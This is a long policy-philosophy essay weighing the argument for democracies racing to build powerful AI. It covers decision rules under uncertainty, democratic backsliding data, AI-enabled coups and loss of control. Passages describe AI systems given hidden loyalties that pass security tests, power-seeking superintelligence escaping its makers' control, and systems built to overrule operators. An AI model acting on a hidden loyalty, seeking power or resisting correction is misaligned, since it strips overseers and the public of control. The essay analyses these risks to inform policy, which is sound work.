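| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, the lake's owners do nothing, because the worst possible result is that they poison the animals and the lake dies anyway. Under minimax regret, they treat the lake, because the most they could regret is a wasted treatment, and they would regret that less than letting a curable lake die.

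An advocate of racing who wants a rule without probabilities should therefore choose minimax regret. Let L be the harm of rival lock-in and C the harm of racing, on the same scale. If the democracies race and it makes no difference, they do worse by C than if they had held back. If they hold back when racing would have prevented lock-in, they do worse by L − C than if they had raced. Racing has the smaller maximum regret whenever C is less than half of L, and most people would think a permanent tyranny is much more than twice as bad as racing.

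Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this counts as precaution. Hansson thought precaution meant avoiding the worst outcome, so he defended maximin and would have left the lake alone. Chisholm and Clarke argued in 1993 for minimax regret, because it gives some weight to forgone benefits and supports measures that might not work if the possible damage is large enough. Advocates of racing can reasonably side with Chisholm and Clarke, but they must then estimate L and C, which maximin doesn't require. Minimax regret is also very permissive. If two schemes cost the same, it supports one with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing lock-in as firmly as one that would probably work.

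### When is maximin a reasonable rule?

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He thought that maximin suited this choice, but described it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner adapted Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He was trying to make sense of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before science has proved that it will happen. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Gardiner thought maximin plausible when four conditions hold:

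1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The choosers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Sunstein repeats an example of Gardiner's in which the rule works well. Option A either pays the chooser 100 dollars or gets him shot. Option B either pays him 50 dollars or gets him a slap on the wrist. If he has no idea of the probabilities, he would be foolish to risk his life for an extra 50 dollars. The rule works here because option B rules out being shot. If he might be shot under either option, the worst case would give him no reason to prefer one over the other.

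#### No reliable probabilities

The argument for racing only partly meets the condition about probabilities. Amodei writes that he does not intend to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". But in the same essay he says the odds of overcoming AI's risks are good, estimates that China is several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in quantity, and thinks the critical period very probably falls within those years. Anthropic compares the two countries' chip output. Such figures are evidence about who is likely to win, and advocates rely on them when they argue that chip controls will work.

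The figures are much less useful for judging whether a year's lead could overcome a nuclear power, or whether an AI system could keep a regime in place for centuries. On these questions advocates are closer to Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, and which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein thinks such uncertainty can arise when an event is new or unrepeatable, or when the parts of a system interact in ways that nobody can foresee. He borrows Elster's example of a political scientist who could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number. It is at least as hard to say how likely an autocracy is to last forever.

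Sunstein nevertheless considers pure Knightian uncertainty "pretty rare". Regulators can usually say that the chance of a disaster lies within some range, perhaps between 1 and 5 per cent, which he calls bounded uncertainty. But he doubts that anybody has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. The argument for racing involves bounded uncertainty about who is ahead and something close to pure uncertainty about what being ahead would bring.

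Advocates of racing must know something about the probabilities to claim that racing lowers the chance of lock-in, but that knowledge gives them less reason to use a rule that ignores probabilities. Their best reply is that people can know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. A driver may have no idea how likely she is to crash and still know that a seat belt makes her safer. That is reason enough to wear one, since it takes almost no effort, but she would want to know how much safer it would make her before making a large sacrifice for it.

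#### Little concern for further gains

The condition about gains assumes that maximin guarantees the chooser an acceptable minimum. In Gardiner's example, the chooser can make sure of suffering nothing worse than a slap by following maximin. Racing guarantees no such minimum, because the democracies might race and still end up under permanent foreign rule.

Gardiner's everyday example of precaution is buying insurance, which pays out whenever the house burns down. Racing offers no such guarantee, because even a faster democratic effort may come too late to prevent authoritarian lock-in.

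Most advocates also care about the gains. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might make economies grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year, and he expects a far better world once humanity has got past the dangers. An advocate could answer with the economist Jonathan Aldred's reading of the condition, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Many people would count a permanent world dictatorship among these. But this only explains why advocates would give up gains for safety, and it does not make racing safe.

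Whether this condition is met also depends on cost. Gardiner thought that climate change met it because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was manageable for the world economy. Sunstein doubts that even climate change meets it, since much more expensive energy could cause suffering and poverty. He also observes that maximin is trivial when caution is nearly free, since anyone would pay a dollar to remove an uncertain risk of catastrophe. The condition therefore fits badly with the claim that democracies must win at almost any cost.

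#### Unacceptable and realistic outcomes

The condition about unacceptable outcomes is easy to meet, because almost everyone would find rival lock-in unacceptable. But Gardiner included this condition because a cautious choice should protect people from such an outcome, and here rival lock-in can follow from either choice.

Whether rival lock-in counts as realistic depends on how much evidence a threat needs. The bioethicist David Resnik, who has his own version of the precautionary principle, thinks a threat can be plausible even if it is almost certain not to happen. He lists possible signs of plausibility, including coherence, precedent and analogy with known cases. Rival lock-in is coherent, and the surveillance in Xinjiang is a partial analogy, but lock-in has no precedent.

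On balance, rival lock-in seems credible enough to count in worst-case reasoning. It would be unreasonable to dismiss it only because it has never happened, since nobody has ever had powerful AI either. Amodei applies a similar standard to the danger that AI might turn on its makers. He criticises pessimists who mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof, but he still takes the danger seriously because it is plausible and he has seen AI systems behave unpredictably. Anyone who counts rival lock-in on these grounds must also count equally plausible disasters, including any that racing might cause.

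### Avoiding catastrophe at any cost

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Neil Manson showed what can go wrong with a rule that considers only catastrophe. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains his objection. Manson divided every version of the precautionary principle into a harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. In the version he called the catastrophe principle, the harm is catastrophic and its mere possibility is enough to require the remedy.

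Manson compared this with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering, however unlikely that seemed. Critics reply that there might instead be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes anyone who believes out of fear, so possibility alone supports belief and unbelief equally. Manson argued that any precaution might likewise cause a catastrophe of its own, so a rule that requires people to avoid any possible catastrophe will also forbid the precaution.

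The argument for racing leads to a contradiction even if rival lock-in is the only disaster the government must avoid. If the democracies hold back, the rival may get to powerful AI first and lock in its rule. If they race, they may build a powerful model that the rival steals and uses to lock in its rule. A government that must avoid rival lock-in no matter what therefore has to both race and not race. The contradiction gets worse if the government must also avoid other disasters no matter what.

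Advocates can answer that Manson attacked the weakest version of the principle, and that they fear only credible threats. But Turner and Hartzell argue that if the standard of evidence is too strict, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where people need it. Advocates need a standard that counts lock-in by a rival as a credible threat but not the theft of a powerful model. It is hard to see what that standard could be, since Anthropic already accuses Chinese labs of copying American models, while no autocracy has ever achieved lock-in.

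In a related objection from 2005, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because regulating something and leaving it alone both carry some risk. The economist Alan Randall replied that this follows only if the two risks are about equal, which they usually aren't. This is a good reply, and advocates of racing can use it, since they think holding back is much more dangerous. But they would have to show that it is by comparing how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be.

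The words "at any cost" cause a further problem. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle, which illustrate how hard it is to combine this kind of precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. Amodei does accept trade-offs, which makes his position more sensible, but he then needs a way to decide how much to give up for a given gain in safety, and maximin does not provide one.

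Sunstein imagines a society to show where refusing to make trade-offs could lead. The society faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many dangers that are less severe but still extremely bad, some of them 90 per cent likely. It can remove any danger, but at a high price. If it follows maximin, it spends heavily on the possible catastrophes and may have nothing left for the lesser dangers, even the very likely ones.

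He does not reject maximin altogether. He thinks it makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following it does not cause very large losses. It fits the race badly because the worst cases are equal and the possible gains are very different. Another passage in his article helps advocates more. He considers it reasonable to take strong protective measures, even if people end up taking too many, when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be unwise. That is close to Amodei's position and is a reasonable attitude to danger, but it supports racing only if racing protects people.

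The answer can also depend on whether decisions are judged one at a time or as a series. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that each decision to develop a slightly better AI system may add too little risk to call for caution, while the whole series adds a great deal. No neutral rule settles which way to judge them. Similarly, a one-month pause would hardly change the chance of rival lock-in, but repeated pauses might lose the lead. Judging each pause separately and the race as a whole therefore makes pausing look safe, while doing the reverse makes racing look safe.

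### The argument as an expected-value claim

Advocates can repair the argument by dropping maximin and arguing instead that racing lowers the chance of rival lock-in, which would be so terrible that even a small reduction in that chance is worth a great deal. Sunstein (2020) accepts this kind of reasoning. In *Maximin*, he calls the maximin rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but allows that it may make sense to eliminate worst cases that are very bad and not improbable, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support doing so.

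Let h be the probability of rival lock-in if the democracies hold back, and r the probability if they race. As before, L is the harm of lock-in and C the cost of racing. Racing has the higher expected value if (h − r) × L exceeds C. This version allows for the possibility that the democracies race and lose, because it counts even a partial reduction in the probability of lock-in.

The argument can also succeed even if rival lock-in is unlikely. In the earlier example, steps 1 to 4 all hold one time in sixteen. Suppose, again with invented odds, that racing changes who gets to powerful AI first in one in five of those cases. Racing then lowers the probability of rival lock-in by one in eighty, or 1.25 percentage points, and is worthwhile if lock-in would be more than 80 times as bad as all the downsides of racing combined. Many people would accept that lock-in is that bad if the only downside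 were the money spent.

The case for racing depends on the difference between h and r. Advocates usually concentrate on how likely rival lock-in is, but a large h is no reason to race if r is just as large. Someone who is almost certain that China will win has little reason to race, and so does someone who is almost certain that it can't, because neither expects racing to change the result.

Advocates must also give lock-in a finite value. If they treat the harm of an endless tyranny as infinite so that it outweighs every other harm, and lock-in is possible whether democracies race or hold back, then both options have an infinitely bad expected value and are tied again. With a finite value, advocates have to say roughly how much worse lock-in would be than the other things that could go wrong.

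C has to include every harm that racing might cause, and it also depends on the alternative. A government that holds back from a sprint could still control chip exports and protect its labs from theft. If those measures bring the probability of lock-in down from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, and a sprint would bring it down to 2 per cent, then the added benefit of the sprint is one percentage point rather than three.

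A harder problem is where the estimates would come from. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have argued that people's choices can reveal a probability for any event, so a government that decides to race has in effect already estimated how much racing helps. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also reveal probabilities when they react to cars and strangers, but that does not make those probabilities reliable. Another suggestion is to treat every circumstance as equally likely when nobody knows better. With the two circumstances in the table for the race, racing would have a one-in-two chance of preventing lock-in. If the democracies added a third, in which the rival never locks in its rule, the chance would fall to one in three. Sunstein calls this method essentially arbitrary.

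Sunstein points out that if a rule would cost 100 million dollars and bring benefits of between 150 million and 5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they cannot say where in that range the benefits will fall. Racing fails this test because its smallest plausible benefit does not exceed its largest plausible cost. The benefit is zero if the rival wins anyway, and negative if racing helps the rival.

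People who still want to give the worst case special attention can give it extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) explains how, and bases the precautionary principle on avoiding risk rather than on a dislike of unknown probabilities. A simple way to add the weight is to square the probability of the good outcome before using it in the calculation. Suppose that racing raises the chance of avoiding lock-in from 90 to 95 per cent. The weighted figure rises from 81 to about 90 per cent, so the improvement counts for almost twice as much as in an ordinary calculation. If racing raises the chance from 10 to 15 per cent, the weighted figure rises only from 1 to about 2 per cent. This method therefore gives a cautious person more reason to race than an ordinary calculation would give if lock-in is already unlikely, and less if it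 is almost inevitable. Advocates still have to estimate the probabilities.

If lock-in is bad enough, C hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether racing makes lock-in more or less likely. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that racing lowers the probability of lock-in by two percentage points, and a 40 per cent chance that it raises it by three, because the rival steals the results. The expected reduction and the expected increase are both 1.2 points, so on balance racing does not change the risk of lock-in. Assuming a worse lock-in would not help the advocate, because it would increase the harm that racing might prevent and the harm that it might cause in the same proportion.

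## Could the winning democracy become the permanent autocracy?

Racing might bring about the permanent autocracy it is supposed to prevent, because whoever controls an AI that can defeat a foreign rival could also turn it on their own country. This danger is called domestic entrenchment, meaning irreversible rule by a leader, faction or company inside the democracy that won the race. Few serious advocates of racing deny the danger, and Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI just below the CCP among the actors he fears. The argument for racing can still hold if tyranny at home would be less terrible than lock-in by a rival, or easier to undo.

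### How an advantage over rivals works at home

The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over all others. Katzke and Futerman point out that, on the same assumption, the few people who control the system would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. They might run a company, head the project or belong to one part of the national security establishment. An advocate cannot easily accept the first claim and reject the second, because seizing power at home is easier and does not require finding an enemy's nuclear submarines.

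A would-be dictator in a democracy depends on human helpers, as past autocrats did, and any officer, official or analyst can refuse, resign or call a reporter. Suppose an illegal plan needs 20 people and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. The plan then has about a 12 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and only three people need to know, the chance rises to 73 per cent. This calculation assumes that people decide independently. In practice one person's refusal can encourage others, but involving fewer people weakens that effect too.

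Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the extreme case, in which a government uses an automated drone army to make itself impossible to remove. The drones might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to resist, and the seizure of power might happen very quickly or in secret.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three routes to a coup. In the first, a head of government or military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. In the second, people inside an AI project give its systems a hidden loyalty, which passes every security test and which the systems act on only once the armed forces depend on them. In the third, a small group keeps the most capable models to itself and uses them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until it is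 strong enough to take over. Officers and legislators could at least see the first happening. A hidden loyalty is harder to guard against, because the plotters might hold no public office and could act even under an honest elected government and sound laws.

One remedy is to design AI systems to refuse some orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons should answer to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate authority. If this worked, it could be a better safeguard than relying on people to refuse, because nobody could frighten or bribe the machine.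 But the people who train a system decide what it will refuse, so the public would need some way to check their work. A system that can overrule its operators is also harder to correct if its principles are wrong.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any such limits could hold. They suggest that the best available result might then be "enlightened despotism", which is not what supporters of democracy are racing for. This conclusion depends on using superintelligence as the test case, since no institution can easily restrain something far stronger than itself. Limits would be much more plausible if several companies and government agencies had AI of similar strength, but then nobody would have the decisive advantage that the argument for racing assumes.

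### What a race adds to the danger

Advocates of racing can fairly object that powerful AI would threaten democratic institutions however slowly a country built it, so the case against racing should count only the danger that racing adds. Katzke and Futerman say it adds a good deal, because a country in a race would have to develop the technology quickly, in secret and without public input. Judges cannot rule on a programme they have never heard of, and reporters cannot easily investigate it. Strict security is the obvious protection against the theft that Aschenbrenner feared, but it also puts the work in fewer hands and may make it harder for citizens to watch.

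The description fits a government crash programme, such as the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, much better than a commercial race. American companies sell their models to the public and compete with each other, so no single group has the technology to itself. This competition gives some protection against a coup, which is a reason for advocates to be wary of a single national project, even if it would be faster.

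Amodei thinks the AI companies themselves also belong on the list of dangers because they have the data centres, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, whom they might manipulate. They lack the legitimacy and physical infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need to do to acquire them would be illegal or very suspicious. He cites the British East India Company, which came to act like a government, and concludes that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. As an example of a check, he gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Since Anthropic designed the trust, outsiders have good reason to want other checks as well.

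Democracy could also weaken without anyone plotting against it. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers shared power and finds that they often did so because they needed something in return. They needed many soldiers and the taxes to pay for them, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Industrialists needed educated workers, which gave those workers bargaining power. AI that can fight and work would reduce both needs. It would also help autocrats gather and use information, which they have long struggled to do.

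Von Knebel reviews existing theories and deliberately concentrates on reforms led by elites, so the review is less informative about countries where people forced their rulers out. Some of the evidence is also mixed, and studies disagree, for example, about whether democracies are more innovative. Even so, von Knebel identifies a danger that a ban on coups would not remove. It exists whether a democracy moves quickly or slowly, but a slower transition would give voters more time to secure their position while governments still need them.

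### How often do democracies survive a decline?

Advocates often assume that the winner would remain democratic. The historical evidence gives them some support, but according to a well-known statistic in von Knebel's paper, only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once autocratization (a substantial and lasting loss of democratic quality) has begun.

The figure comes from *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021), which covers democracies from 1900 to 2019 and uses an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. An episode of autocratization starts when a country's score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score recovers clearly or stops falling for several years. Democracy has broken down if the country becomes a closed autocracy, or if it becomes an electoral autocracy (one that still holds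 elections) and remains one for at least one election or five years.

| Period | Episodes that had ended by 2019 | Democracy survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1992 | 37 | 8 | 22% |
| 1993–2019 | 47 | 11 | 23% |
| Total | 84 | 19 | 23% |

The researchers found 96 episodes in 64 countries, but 12 were still under way in 2019, so their outcomes were unknown.

The figure of a fifth applies only to democracies already in serious decline, and most are not. Democracies avoided the start of an episode of decline in about 98 per cent of the years in which one could have begun. But a yearly risk of 2.2 per cent adds up to about a one in five chance of entering an episode over a decade. If 77 per cent of episodes end in breakdown, an average democracy has about a 15 per cent chance of entering an episode within ten years that eventually destroys it. A rich country with strong courts and a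 long democratic history should face a lower risk. Boese and colleagues found that stronger judicial limits on the executive and more past experience of democracy were associated with better odds both of avoiding decline and of surviving it, while wealth was associated only with avoiding it.

The definition of an episode also makes survival look rarer. A country that slipped by 0.05 and then recovered does not appear in the table, so countries that stopped their decline early are not counted as successes. The 23 per cent is therefore the survival rate for democracies that had already declined substantially.

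The United States has moved between categories as the data have changed. Boese and colleagues dated the start of its decline to 2016 and listed it among the unfinished cases. By January 2025, a policy brief from V-Dem, the Gothenburg institute that compiles the index, listed it with Brazil and Poland as a recent example of a democracy that had avoided breakdown. Richard Youngs, writing for the European Democracy Hub, has since singled out events in the United States from that month onwards as a cause for concern. A country can enter the danger zone more than once, including the country that advocates most want to win the race.

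On whether tyranny can be undone, the brief is more encouraging. V-Dem found that 46 per cent of all episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 ended in a "U-turn", in which democracy broke down but then returned. Since 1994 the same has happened after 54 per cent of breakdowns. (The brief counts only nine democracies that avoided breakdown altogether, fewer than the 19 in the earlier study, although it covers four more years. The two counts evidently classify some cases differently, so it is safer to say that survival is rare than to rely on an exact rate.)

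When democracies have recovered from a decline, the decline has usually stopped within about four years and reversed within about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its former level of democracy after a decline that lasted more than ten years. Rulers who stayed in power for a decade have so far had a good chance of keeping it for much longer.

The means of recovery matter even more for the argument about AI. V-Dem credits past recoveries to independent courts, fair elections, united oppositions, mass protests and, in many cases, pressure from abroad. Almost all of these work because a ruler needs other people. Protesters can win because police officers may stop shooting, and a court's judgment matters because officials may carry it out. Past recoveries are good evidence that democracies can recover from rulers who depend on human cooperation, but they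 are little evidence about a ruler who does not. Boese and colleagues' figure is even less evidence about such a ruler, because they did not study what happened after a breakdown.

### Amodei's limits on democracies

Advocates who accept the danger reply that democracies can arm themselves and still restrain their own governments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls democracies "the immune system we need to fight autocracies", and adds that, like an immune system, they may turn on the people they protect. He notes that some safeguards against this are already eroding in some democracies, and that AI could bypass others because its tools need so few people to operate.

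He responds by treating the four tools of AI repression differently. He regards mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home as completely illegitimate. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice, since a democracy may need both to defend itself, but only with close scrutiny. He fears that with too few "fingers on the button", one person or a handful could command a drone army without anyone else's agreement. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to supervise such systems directly.

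The surveillance limit shows why existing law may not be enough. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects Americans from unreasonable searches, but Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating it. Until now nobody could have listened to all the recordings, whereas AI could transcribe them and work out how loyal each citizen was. Agencies can also buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. He would close that loophole, ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, including by the police, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. He would support a constitutional amendment if necessary.

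These are sensible proposals, and most would not set the United States back in a race with China. A ban on armed drones over American cities, for example, would not slow the training of AI models. But Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that in those years AI might go from a toy to his "country of geniuses". If he is right about the speed, the technology could arrive before the limits do, and a sprint would make that more likely. Unlike an immune system, a government must also agree to be restrained, and it may want the powers that he would forbid.

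### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic has already tried to hold a government to some of these limits. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were mixed. OpenAI meanwhile made an agreement with the department that it said contained similar limits.

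The government had a reasonable case. Elected officials answer to Congress, the courts and the voters, so they have a better claim than a company's unelected managers to decide how the armed forces use their tools. Amodei's own warnings about companies support this point. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit if, as he argues, much frightening surveillance is already lawful. Anthropic lost government business because of its stand, which makes the stand hard to dismiss as a sales tactic, though a reputation for caution is also worth something to the company.

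The dispute is mildly encouraging for advocates of racing, because it took place in public, the company could go to court, and the government did not simply get its way. It is also a warning, because a contract term is a poor substitute for a law if the customer can escape it by changing suppliers. In a crash programme run by the government, there might be no supplier able to refuse and no public argument at all. The models in question were also far weaker than those the race is about, so the dispute tested how American institutions handle pressure over AI, but not how they would cope with a ruler who no longer needed them.

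### Are mistakes easier to correct in a democracy?

Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state who directs Stanford's Hoover Institution, offers a different defence in Stanford Engineering's podcast interview *The future of emerging technologies*. She puts herself in the "run hard and run fast category" and accepts that mistakes will happen. "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy," she says, because Congress will hold hearings and journalists will investigate. She predicts that China would hide its mistakes, as she says it did with COVID. For the same reason, she favours a light touch on regulation.

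This is a strong argument about accidents. If a model turns out to help criminals, or a company releases something dangerous, a free press makes it more likely that people will find out in time to act. A free press also gives democracies an advantage that doesn't depend on their leaders being better people.

The argument that hearings and reporting can correct abuses is much weaker when applied to a seizure of power. A leader seizing power would first target the people who could expose him, including the legislators who hold hearings and the reporters. Exposure also takes time, so if a takeover by AI were as fast as Amodei fears, the hearings would come after it, with nobody left to enforce their findings. The argument also counts against a secret race, since reporters and legislators can correct only what they can see. It therefore supports open development and strong oversight, which are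 hard to reconcile with some of the speed that Rice wants.

### As bad as rival lock-in?

Whether tyranny at home would be easier to reverse depends on how far it had gone. A democracy in decline can recover, and often has. Domestic entrenchment is by definition the point after which recovery is impossible, so an entrenched American ruler would be no easier to remove than an entrenched Chinese one. Advocates can plausibly claim that a democracy is less likely to reach that point, because a dictator would first have to overcome courts, elections and a free press that the CCP does not face. But that is a claim about probability, and anyone who gives lock-in by a rival full weight, however unlikely it is, must do the same for domestic entrenchment.

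Advocates might say instead that a home-grown tyranny would be milder. Its ruler would come from a society used to free speech and private life, and might leave more of both intact, while a foreign conqueror might treat the conquered with contempt. This is possible, but someone who would seize permanent power is not typical of a liberal society. If winning the race brought a decisive advantage, whoever captured the winning government would inherit that advantage, and people in India or Brazil would live under a world dictatorship whichever country won. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, provided the United States stays liberal and democratic.

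Outside pressure has often helped countries recover, and Boese and colleagues found that democracies with more democratic neighbours were more likely to survive a decline. Caplan similarly argues that free rivals unsettle totalitarian states. If a democracy won completely and later became a tyranny, it would have no strong rivals left to exert this pressure. Domestic tyranny would therefore be hardest to undo after the complete victory that a sprint is meant to achieve. A modest lead, with other free countries close behind, would be safer in this respect but would offer less protection against an authoritarian rival.

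Amodei's coalition of democracies could provide some of this outside pressure, because he would require its members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and the main penalty for breaking the rules would be losing the coalition's benefits. The United States would supply many of those benefits, so it would be the hardest member to expel.

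The comparison then depends on how much a sprint changes each danger. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a sprint would lower the chance of rival lock-in by one percentage point more than export controls and better security would. If it also raised the chance of domestic entrenchment by half a point, it would be worthwhile on these two dangers alone. If it raised that chance by a point and a half, it would do more harm than good, unless tyranny at home were less than two-thirds as bad as rival lock-in. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either change. But democracies can partly control how much a sprint raises the domestic risk, so advocates of a sprint have as much reason as anyone to get the limits on domestic use into law before the race is won.

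## What if the winner cannot control the AI it builds?

Laws on the domestic use of AI protect people from whoever gives the system its orders, but not from a system that stops following orders. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and nobody can correct or stop them. None of the six steps in the argument for racing includes this possibility. According to step 2, the first state with powerful AI may gain a decisive advantage over all others, which assumes that the AI does what that state wants.

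The leading advocates know about the danger, and they usually answer that a country with a large lead would have time to make its systems safe.

### An AI that could defeat a great power

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argue that those assumptions make losing control of the AI both more likely and more severe.

Advocates of racing expect superintelligence to be able to defeat any army. If the country that built such a system lost control of it, the country could not rely on its own army to stop it, and its survival would be threatened. Nuclear weapons do not pose this problem, because they do nothing until somebody launches them. A superintelligence could act on its own, and much of its military value would come from that ability.

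This shows what an uncontrolled system could do, but not that it would do it. It might pursue some harmless aim, or be useless. Katzke and Futerman reply that engineers may specify the wrong goals, and that even with the right ones a system may learn something slightly different in training. They add that a sufficiently intelligent system might seek power whatever its goals were, because power helps with almost any goal. This is a theoretical prediction about systems that nobody has built. But advocates of racing reason similarly about China when they say its present intentions matter less than what it could do with a decisive advantage.

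A decisive advantage would probably require a sudden jump in AI ability, which would make losing control more likely. Methods that work on one generation may fail on a far stronger one, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones. A race makes this worse by drawing researchers and computing power away from work on control.

An advocate might answer that a country could win by pulling ahead gradually. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely than a sudden jump, since rivals would see it coming and could steal the technology or attack it, and gradual gains tend to spread across borders. Export controls are meant to prevent that spread, so someone who thinks they will last longer than Amodei expects can still hope for a slower, safer victory.

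The two researchers take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they conclude that the race assumption implies a high probability of it. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that the probability is higher if AI improves suddenly than if it improves slowly. If the risk in a slow transition were one in a million, even a tenfold increase would hardly matter. But experts disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control, so nobody can be confident that the risk is that small.

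### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the care that developers take. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

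Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability largely decides the race, and when µ is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

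The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Teams might reach it by gradually reducing their precautions in response to each other. The table gives the chance of disaster at this equilibrium, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
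|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity makes disaster less likely, because a team that can tolerate a rival's victory has less reason to gamble to prevent it. Extra teams usually make disaster more likely, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, if µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

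The researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Whether it is worse for each team to know only its own capability or for all teams to know everyone's depends on the enmity between them and the importance of skill. In 2013 the researchers thought that AI developers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish their models' benchmark scores, so the case where everyone's capability is known is probably closer to the truth.

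These results are in tension with the need to guard against tyranny at home. Merging teams would usually make the race safer in the model, but competition between American companies also protects against a coup. Secrecy might likewise discourage gambling, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make it harder to build trust.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. Few of these programmes could afford the computing power that the most advanced systems need, so the number overstates the danger. But the concern still applies to those few, because only the winner's precautions matter in the model.

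The percentages in the table depend on the assumption that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which may be far too pessimistic, so they are not forecasts. The model also treats the race as a single choice, although real developers can change their minds as they learn more. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every competitor a payoff of 0 after a disaster, which assumes that a disaster would hurt them all equally. That is reasonable for an AI that nobody could stop, but less so for an accident that mainly damages its maker.

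The most important assumption is that safety slows a developer down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this assumption explicitly: it takes racing to involve a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. If careful work were also the fastest way to build powerful AI, most of the danger in the model would disappear.

### When does cutting corners pay?

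A made-up example shows how much depends on enmity. Suppose a democracy that takes full care has a 40 per cent chance of winning the race and no risk of disaster. If it cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, but any win has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster. A win by the rival carries no risk of disaster. As in the model, a safe win scores 1, a rival's safe win scores 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster scores 0.

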